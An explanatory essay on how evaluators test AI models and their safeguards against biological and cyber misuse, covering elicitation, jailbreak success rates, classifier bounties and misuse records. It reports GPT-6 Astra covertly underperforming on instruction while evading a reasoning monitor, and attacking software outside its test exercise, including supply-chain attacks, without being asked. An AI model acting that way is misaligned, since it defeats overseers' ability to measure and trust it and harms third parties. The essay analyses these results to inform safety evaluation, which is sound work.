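Even without refusals, a model may do worse in a test than it would for a determined user. The evaluator may have chosen poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Finding and fixing such problems is called elicitation. OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because further training, longer runs or different software around the model could bring out more capability.

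A recent test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much the time allowed can affect results. AISI disabled the safeguards on several OpenAI models and told them to take control of part of a simulated company network. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed but took a median of 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have recorded at least half of those runs as failures. AISI also said that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that the models' abilities "likely exceed what we have shared".

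Extra effort to draw out a model's abilities does not always raise its score. Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the most common answer, which made no difference. On the hacking puzzles, several other methods added at most four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone working privately, but it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. When several different methods all add little, an evaluator has some reason to think the score is near the model's limit, but the evidence covers only the methods tried, and the researchers acknowledged that theirs were fairly simple.

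A score can also be too high. Astra got full marks on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one from memory. A score is a lower bound on ability only if the model worked out the answer instead of reproducing it from memory or finding a shortcut.

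Evaluators do not know the limit of a model's ability, so they can't tell how much of it they have missed. Researchers can get around this by hiding an ability on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes training a model to answer like a strong model when a password surrounds the question, and like a weak model when the password is missing or wrong. Since the researchers know the stronger ability is there, they can try an elicitation method without the password and measure how much of the lost performance it recovers. The choice of password had very little effect on accuracy after locking or after elicitation, so the results do not seem to depend on a particular phrase.

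Like such a lock, refusal training leaves the model with knowledge that ordinary testing does not reveal. Refusal training is much easier to notice, though, because refusals are visible in the transcript. A locked model gives a plausible wrong answer, so an evaluator might reasonably conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could underperform in this less visible way. It instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second model read their written reasoning for signs that they were failing on purpose. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this monitor caught almost all of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

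This tested ability under instruction and did not show that Astra underperforms without being asked. But it makes a low score from an unfiltered model harder to interpret. While a high score that the model has earned shows that it has the ability, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluator failed to bring it out or, for a model as good at concealment as Astra, that the model held back.

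### What a model does unasked

Evaluators also remove safeguards to find out how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers switched off. The model was given a difficult security exercise in a simulated environment, with no live systems involved, to see whether it would attack software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

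The rate seems to depend heavily on how the exercise is set up. Earlier in September, OpenAI had published results from AISI's tests in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and was sometimes right. AISI could not tell how far this affected its behaviour, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often Astra would do the same on real systems. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this sort of activity, which is another reason not to apply the 29.2% to the public product.

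None of these figures measures uplift, because AISI's exercise had no human attacker to help and no control arm. A model that never attacked anything unasked could still be very useful to a criminal who gave it instructions, and often exceeding its instructions would not necessarily make a model useful to a novice.

The two kinds of test also need different versions of the model. To learn how a released model behaves without being asked, an evaluator should leave its training unchanged, because that training shapes the behaviour and a helpful-only version might act quite differently. Switching off only the classifiers suits this purpose, since they would otherwise interrupt the model before anyone could see what it would do.

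AISI told the models to break into a simulated company network, so the test measured their ability to do so. This is closer to the concern behind uplift studies, but the models worked alone, and AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

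## Tests of how well deployed safeguards hold

Evaluators test how easily a deployed system's safeguards fail by leaving them on and having people or programs try to break them. Published results range from an attack success rate under 5% to AISI's claim to have broken every system it has tested. These results can both be true because the tests measured different things.

### What the tests count

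The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of forbidden requests that get a prohibited answer. An evaluator can run thousands of stored prompts through each new version of a system and compare the rates. But the rate doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that worked once from one that works on everything. Suppose 10,000 attempts produce 440 forbidden answers, a success rate of 4.4%. If 440 different jailbreaks each worked on one question, an attacker with a long project would have to find a new one at every step. If a single jailbreak produced all 440 answers, the attacker could keep using it.

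One measure of a safeguard is how long a skilled person takes to find a universal jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert gains significantly only if the answers are reliable, detailed and available for most steps of a project. A novice can't check scientific claims, so a jailbreak that works only now and then is not much use. The time recorded reflects the effort of finding the jailbreak the first time, not of reusing it.

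Evaluators also need to know how many legitimate questions the safeguards refuse. A system that refused every biology question would be very hard to jailbreak but useless to a biologist. A robustness result therefore means little without the refusal rate on legitimate questions for the same version of the system.

### One model, several success rates

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published by the networking and security company Cisco, compares the success rates of different kinds of attack on proprietary models. Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models. In a separate test, the attacker could hold a conversation and adapt to the model's replies. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the conversational attacks succeeded. The rates were 2.19% and 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 18.10% and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

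All three Amazon models, however, resisted conversational attacks better than single prompts, one of them by almost 35 percentage points. The success rate for one method can't be converted into the rate for the other, and the models' ranking changes with the method. Rates also depend on a model's settings. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of conversational attacks by about 45 points.

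A low success rate per prompt can still mean a high chance of eventual success, because a person can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 2.74% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed about half the time. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and a string of them might bring the account to the developer's attention.

Test results depend as much on the questions as on the attack. The single-prompt failures in Cisco's tests were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so a model's overall failure rate may be a poor guide to how it handles questions about biology. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the content filters and standing instructions used in a finished product, so their results are better evidence about refusal training than about a deployed system.

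In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns and obtained information about biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relayed the story under a headline that gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure is probably not specific to biological questions, because it matches the highest conversational rate (88.30%) in Cisco's May report, which covered many kinds of harmful content. Digital Trends also covered the investigation but gives no success rate for the July test. The finding shows that a persistent person could get potentially dangerous answers from all three products, but without the number of failed conversations, readers cannot tell how reliably.

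### Anthropic's bounties of 2025

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use a language model to generate training examples from it. They then train one classifier to screen the user's messages and another to screen the answer as the model produces it, so the system can cut the answer off partway through.

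Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding faults. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions.

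That result depends on what counted as an answer. An automated grader compared each response with a list of the details that a good answer would contain. Nobody passed on all ten questions when a pass required half the detail that an unrestricted model gave, and nobody passed on more than six when it required a similar level of detail. One report appeared to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let participants see up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the output. They did not count it because the classifier had worked, although the error would still have helped an attacker.

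The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic therefore built an improved version and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals, about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

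These findings come from two systems. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack by people in the bounty. Its successor hardly ever refused an innocent question, but at that point it had been tested only on stored prompts.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

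Anthropic pointed out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the system. Both points are fair, but the demonstration ended just as people were starting to succeed, and a longer one would probably have produced more jailbreaks.

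### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further attacks on the original design and a series of replacements for it. The original classifiers judged the question and the answer separately. Some attackers scattered a request through innocent-looking text, and others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. The researchers, all at Anthropic, responded with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

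This took more compute, so they next put a smaller classifier in front to decide which conversations needed a closer look. In the final version, a test of the model's internal activations that takes very little compute runs on all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

The researchers ran a bounty on each design, again with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. A universal jailbreak had to get that level of detail on all eight.

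| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
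| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The classifiers now cost far less to run, which makes them much easier to use in a commercial product. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the tests found so few vulnerabilities. If the final version were no more robust than the two-stage one, a test of 198,000 queries would still find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. If it were no more robust than the original design, that would still happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent, but attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payment scheme partway through the series.

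The two-stage system's results depended heavily on who was attacking it. Nobody in its bounty found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The final version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of work by bounty participants. This is good evidence about attackers of similar skill, but the two-stage system had also looked unbroken until a different group tried it.

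The improvement in refusals also looks larger in the summary than in the detailed results. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. But when they measured the original design themselves, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final version refuses about a third less than that, and slightly more than the two intermediate designs.

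### Hours of expert time

AISI measures safeguards by how long its specialists need to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The report also compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The earlier one took about 10 minutes to break and the later one more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

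AISI's seven hours and the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties are not directly comparable. AISI timed one team of specialists from start to success, while Anthropic added up the time of everyone who took part, including people who never came close. Anthropic's figure for individual discoveries is much closer to AISI's. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks of the original classifier design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. This figure is more relevant than the total because a determined attacker is one person or one group. The total mainly shows how rare successful attackers are among those who try.

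Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the AISI team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that the specialists already knew a public attack that worked on the earlier system, so they broke it in 10 minutes, while the later system required a new attack. The 40-fold increase therefore reflects both stronger safeguards and the lack of a ready-made attack. Once someone published an attack on the later system, breaking it might also take only minutes. Davies also said that his team's methods had grown more sophisticated whenever the defences improved, so an hour of its work in 2025 was a harder test than an hour in 2024.

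The time needed to jailbreak a model varies widely, even among recent systems. AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies attributed the differences to how much each company had invested in defending a particular subject. The result for one developer's biology safeguards therefore does not show how well another developer's safeguards, or the same model's other safeguards, will hold.

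More capable models do not necessarily resist attack better. When AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their robustness in a public attack competition, it found a very weak correlation (R² = 0.097), with capability accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. A rise in measured uplift from one model generation to the next therefore does not show whether the public product became more or less dangerous.

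AISI expected a novice to need far longer than its specialists to develop a comparable attack, which is surely right for someone starting from nothing. That expectation is less reassuring if automated tools can do the specialists' work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### OpenAI's tests in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the system card for its mid-2026 models, reports that the company spent more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which would take a single A100 chip about 80 years. This figure shows how much computation OpenAI used, but to judge the safeguards, a reader would also need to know how many jailbreaks the search found and how quickly it was still finding new ones when the models went on sale.

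The available results from outside testers concern cyberattacks more than biology. AISI tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model took several steps on its own. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Testers often face this problem, because prompt fixes help users but also make published test results out of date.

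OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks that testers found in earlier rounds. These checks are necessary because retraining could reopen an old fault, but they measure resistance only to known attacks. In AISI's comparison, specialists spent seven hours on the later system because the known attacks no longer worked.

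### What a jailbroken answer is worth

To see how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers, Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. The researchers then put the same harmless questions through two jailbreaks that had worked against the original classifiers. Accuracy fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

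Each question on the test has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model normally scores about 49 points above that. With the better jailbreak it scored 24 points above guessing, about half its normal advantage, and with the worse one it lost most of that advantage, scoring 7 points above. Someone using the worse jailbreak would get many confident wrong answers.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as consistent with two earlier studies, *StrongREJECT* (2024) and *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Their result shows that it still occurred in one of the strongest models of 2025. But because one of the two jailbreaks reduced the model's accuracy much less than the other, they concluded that attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

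AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, which suggests that jailbreaks can leave a model's capability largely intact. This is compatible with the loss of capability seen in attacks on Anthropic's classifiers if the loss depends on the jailbreak used. Those attacks had to scatter the request and disguise the answer, which gave the model extra work, and a simpler attack on a less heavily guarded system might avoid the loss. Strong safeguards may therefore make jailbreaks rarer and also worsen the answers obtained through those that remain. An uplift study with a helpful-only model would not measure the second effect, so it would overstate what a user of such a jailbreak could get.

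The bounties partly account for the quality of answers, because their graders require a certain amount of detail, but a detailed answer can still be inaccurate. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write the lists of expected details, so an answer that repeated the model's mistakes could score well. AISI similarly warns, in its comparison of attack times, that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the information may be wrong or beyond a novice's understanding.

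### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic publishes refusal rates as shares of all its traffic, most of which has nothing to do with dangerous biology. Suppose one conversation in 500 concerns a sensitive but legitimate biological question, and a classifier blocks a quarter of those. The classifier would refuse only 0.05% of all conversations, but a virologist would find the model nearly unusable. According to Digital Trends, the *Wall Street Journal* found that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers' work at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

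*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) measured refusals on a public set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The set was designed to reveal excessive refusals, and a second person had not yet checked its labels, so these are not the rates an average biologist would encounter. They show how much the refusal rate for sensitive questions can differ from the rate for all traffic.

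Mahato's main concern was to work out which safeguard deserves the credit, or the blame, when a request fails. A company that builds a product on someone else's model often adds its own filter, and the final result does not reveal which of the two stopped a request. Let P be 1 if the model's provider refuses a request and 0 if it does not. Let D be 1 if the later filter intervenes, by blocking the answer, editing it or adding a warning, and 0 if it does not. The final intervention is then

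I = P + (1 − P)D

If the provider refuses, P is 1, the second term is 0 and the filter has no effect. If the provider answers, P is 0 and the outcome depends entirely on D. Suppose a provider refuses 30 out of 100 requests and the filter stops 20 of the other 70. In total, 50 requests fail, and anyone who tested only the finished product might attribute all 50 failures to the filter.

One of Mahato's experiments used 47 pairs of prompts. Each pair covered one topic and contained a benign prompt and a "dual-use" one with more potential for harm. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the benign ones (44.7%). Mahato calls the difference between the two rates, 55.3 percentage points, selectivity. Because Claude had already refused every dual-use prompt, adding a filter based on Google's Gemini could only stop more benign ones. It stopped two, and selectivity fell to 51.1 points.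 A simpler filter that checked the wording of the answer changed nothing. All of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones came from Claude, although the final results alone made both combinations appear fairly good at it.

The equation also implies that a product will refuse at least as many legitimate questions as its underlying model does, because a later filter can block more requests but can't reverse a refusal. A company using either of the two Claude models could not keep refusals to 20% or less of the questions in Mahato's set, however lenient its own filter.

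The same accounting applies to Anthropic's 2025 automated test, with the model's own refusals as P and the classifiers as D. Claude alone stopped 14% of the jailbreak prompts, and the guarded system stopped 95.6%. The classifiers must therefore have stopped (95.6 − 14) / 86, or about 95%, of the prompts that would have got past the model. This calculation doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because D covers only the requests that reach the filter. Multiplying two failure rates measured in separate tests would require that assumption, and it could badly overstate the protection if attacks that get past the model tend to get past the classifiers too.

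A filter might also edit an answer but leave the important dangerous content in place. To test whether language models could judge this, Mahato added or removed material in a controlled way and checked whether the models' scores moved in the right direction. When the models scored several criteria at once, they were right between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time, below the 90% Mahato had required in advance. Other ways of asking produced better results, but Mahato still counted the test as failed. The "uplift" in the paper's title refers to changes in benchmark results, not people's performance, and Mahato states that the evidence does not support any claim of reduced biological risk.

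## Records of attempted misuse and expert transcripts

The people who attacked Anthropic's classifiers for a bounty had permission, but developers also keep records of customers who wanted the answers for their own purposes, and have begun to publish a small selection. Biosecurity experts have also given journalists transcripts of alarming answers they received from chatbots. Both kinds of evidence come from real conversations, mostly with released products, which is not true of many uplift studies. But neither shows what the same person could have done without the model.

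### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. The users in these five cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, the company suspected that each user either had hidden their location and identity or had links to a government or military in a country where it doesn't offer Claude.

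| Subject of the research | How the users reached Claude | What happened to their requests |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A platform for dozens of researchers that disguised where they were | A classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application, but Claude later helped edit the research |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A US server and a privacy email service | Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models, helped for several weeks |
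| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and a system for optimising them | An account that evaded regional restrictions | The classifier let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | An account that evaded regional restrictions | The classifier let most of the work through |

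The chikungunya case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found that the request would normally have come through a platform built to get round Anthropic's regional restrictions. The platform used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of its users' conversations. The platform's developers were also using Claude outside that service, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows from them.

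Anthropic gives less detail about how it found the other cases. It traced the orthopoxvirus reseller to servers shared with a group of accounts it had already banned, but it does not explain what led it to the bird flu researcher.

The company banned the accounts it had identified, worked with partners to take down the networks behind the chikungunya platform, and informed governments and other AI developers. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions opened under new identities.

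### Users who did not need a jailbreak

Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The scientists studying venoms, toxins and orthopoxviruses were specialists, and their requests had plausible medical purposes. Claude answered them because Anthropic had not meant to block that kind of request, so these were not jailbreaks. These users instead evaded the limit on who could have an account.

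Some of them did obscure what they were doing. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports, although this may have been meant to hide them from the reports' readers rather than from Anthropic. The chikungunya platform's developers got around refusals by sending sensitive questions to another company's more permissive model. Before releasing an update, they ran a test that failed if any such question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

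Anthropic treats the bird flu case as a success for its classifiers, which it believes forced the researcher onto weaker models. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report that the researcher tried a stronger model and failed, and people also choose small models because they are cheap. From reading the conversations, the company judged that Claude provided limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and help with designing studies. Sonnet 4 had also improved people's plans in Anthropic's own trial, so weaker models may still be useful.

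Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably infer intent in technical work with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that advanced biological help can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well but give less reason for confidence in the second, because such a programme depends on knowing who its users are, and the users in these cases got access with false identities and through resellers. A programme that checks institutions and keeps records would be harder to fool than an ordinary sign-up page, but Anthropic's evidence does not show how much harder.

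Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest documented case of deceiving a model. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests.

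### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On 25 July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Pearl (2026) reports in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that OpenAI told the newspaper most of the questions were about poisons. This makes the figure less informative about catastrophic risk, because it counts someone planning to poison a relative the same as someone trying to start an epidemic.

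Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Accounts of the investigation differ on how many people got such answers. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) suggests that ChatGPT gave workable instructions to all of the hundreds of people who asked. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that only some of them received step-by-step guides, which fits the reviewers' findings better. Neither article gives the number of refusals.

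They also don't explain whether the users who got detailed answers had jailbroken the model. If the users got those answers just by asking, refusal training failed at its most basic task, whereas a jailbreak would make the episode more like the failures outside testers had already demonstrated. The Decoder adds that OpenAI executives had told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid obstructing health researchers. It also reports that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release.

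OpenAI banned the accounts but did not notify the police. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that the company said it trains its models to refuse requests for help in harming people and reports conversations when it finds an imminent and credible risk. US law generally does not require OpenAI to report such requests. The bans show that account monitoring found these users, but a ban can't take back any detailed answers a user has already received. It can cut off the repeated help that OpenAI thinks an attacker would need.

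The *Journal* also found similar requests to Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. CybersecAsia notes that it is unclear whether the people making those requests meant harm or were testing the systems. Pearl reads the *Journal*'s report as strongly implying that the ChatGPT conversations were genuine uses and not organised tests, but a genuine user may still be a novelist or morbidly curious.

### The transcripts given to the *New York Times*

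In April 2026, the *New York Times* described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with its reporters. The article, reprinted as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), reports that publicly available models explained how to obtain genetic material, turn it into a weapon and release it. Some also suggested ways to avoid detection.

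Much of the material came from Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has advised OpenAI and Anthropic. He sometimes posed as a crime writer or an ethicist, but often asked as a scientist interested in virology. An anonymous scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for a virus that had once caused a pandemic. The tool produced an 8,000-word answer, which he thought contained errors but could still have significantly helped a malicious person.

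The article opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who was testing an unreleased chatbot for its developer. The chatbot's plan for an attack disturbed him so much that he went for a walk to clear his head. The developer later added some safeguards, which Relman thought were insufficient. His experience is evidence of what the unreleased model could produce, not of what the public could get from the finished version.

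The newspaper's reporters also tried a standard jailbreak, and ChatGPT discussed details of a lethal virus. They didn't need a jailbreak with Claude. It refused questions about a microbe that attacks crops but suggested switching to an older version, which answered in detail. Anthropic said the suggestion was deliberate, because older models were less likely to provide harmful information. The bird flu researcher had also been getting help from older and weaker models, so a user refused by the newest Claude may still be able to get an answer on Anthropic's own service.

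OpenAI, Anthropic and Google replied that the conversations were not detailed enough to enable someone to cause harm. Google's biologists judged that Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model contained only public and harmless information. Google also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including the request for the virus protocol. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished between producing plausible-sounding text and "giving someone what they'd need to act".

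The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, found some of the strategies for spreading infection creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI.

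### Why a transcript does not measure uplift

The conversations shared with the *New York Times* have no control arm, so it is unclear how long Esvelt would have needed to find the same material with a search engine. It might have taken him an afternoon or a month. A model could save an attacker a great deal of work even if the information was public, as the companies replied.

As an expert, Esvelt also knew which questions to ask and could recognise a good answer, whereas the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial often followed bad advice. An expert's transcript is therefore closer to the most a model can offer than to what an ordinary user would get.

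The experts then chose which conversations to share. Suppose a scientist holds 300 conversations with a chatbot and gives a reporter only the 12 that are alarming. The newspaper's readers see only alarming conversations, although these were 4% of the total. This is the right way to choose conversations when warning a developer about a fault, since one bad answer is enough to show that the fault exists, but it can't show how common the fault is.

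The outside reviewers judged the text, and nobody tested the advice in a laboratory. The anonymous scientist's view that a partly wrong protocol could still help is a prediction about how a reader would use it. He may well be right, but a novice and a trained virologist would probably use the same 8,000 words very differently.

These objections apply to developers' records too. When Anthropic estimates how much Claude helped the bird flu researcher, or when OpenAI's reviewers call an answer accurate, they are making expert judgements without a control group. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse. It has withheld the names of institutions, countries and some biological agents to protect the people involved, which is reasonable but makes its account hard for outsiders to check.

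### What the records leave out

The records are much better evidence of what people try. In one 30-day period, Anthropic looked for activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm. This supports Anthropic's claim that scientists connected to such states want to use American models and will evade restrictions to do so. The cases also show how they do this, including by using resellers or older models and by switching to a competitor after a refusal.

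A developer can count only the malicious users it detects. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people, while a capable attacker can make each request look like normal research. The most skilled attackers are therefore the most likely to be missing from the records. A rise in published cases could also reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

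A developer also sees only what happens on its own service. After the chikungunya platform sent a refused question to another company's model, Anthropic could not see what the researcher received. Someone can also run an open-weight model on a private computer, perhaps with its refusals removed, without leaving a record with any developer.

Companies rarely learn what users do with a chatbot's advice. In August 2025, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a doctor and accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. An investigator told the *New York Times* that the doctor had consulted ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information already available online. Nobody has established whether he would have got as far without a chatbot.

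Pearl describes a case in which members of the militant group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, practised, and then used the motorcycles in a successful attack. If the report is accurate, the advice contributed to violence. Pearl comments that a good book on off-road riding would probably have helped them as well.

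## What a result from an unfiltered model says about the deployed system

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before records of its misuse can accumulate. Much of the evidence available then comes from versions of the model that the public will never use, so the developer has to infer from tests of those versions how much help the released one will give.

A study can test an unfiltered model or the deployed system, and it can find uplift or no uplift. The four combinations support different conclusions.

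| Version tested | Result | What it supports about the deployed system | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Uplift | The model could help these users if its safeguards failed | How much of that help gets past the safeguards, which could be none or all of it |
| Unfiltered | No uplift | The deployed system probably gives these users no uplift either | Effects too small to detect, better elicitation, later models and other users |
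| Deployed | Uplift | Users got help with the safeguards on | How much more they would get without them |
| Deployed | No uplift | These users got no measurable help for the effort they made | Whether the model lacked the knowledge or withheld it |

Uplift from a deployed system is the easiest result to interpret, because people have already received the help. A null result from a deployed system is the hardest, because refusals and the model's lack of knowledge can produce the same score. This may have happened in the RAND trial. When an unfiltered model provides uplift, it is easy to assume too quickly that the deployed system would too. Biologists wrote better protocols with a helpful-only Claude, which showed Anthropic what the model could do for them, but not what Anthropic's classifiers would have let through.

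### When "no uplift" carries over

The most useful of the four would be a null result from an unfiltered model, because it could clear a deployed system without testing the safeguards. People who gain nothing from a model that answers every question should also gain nothing from the same model when it refuses some of them.

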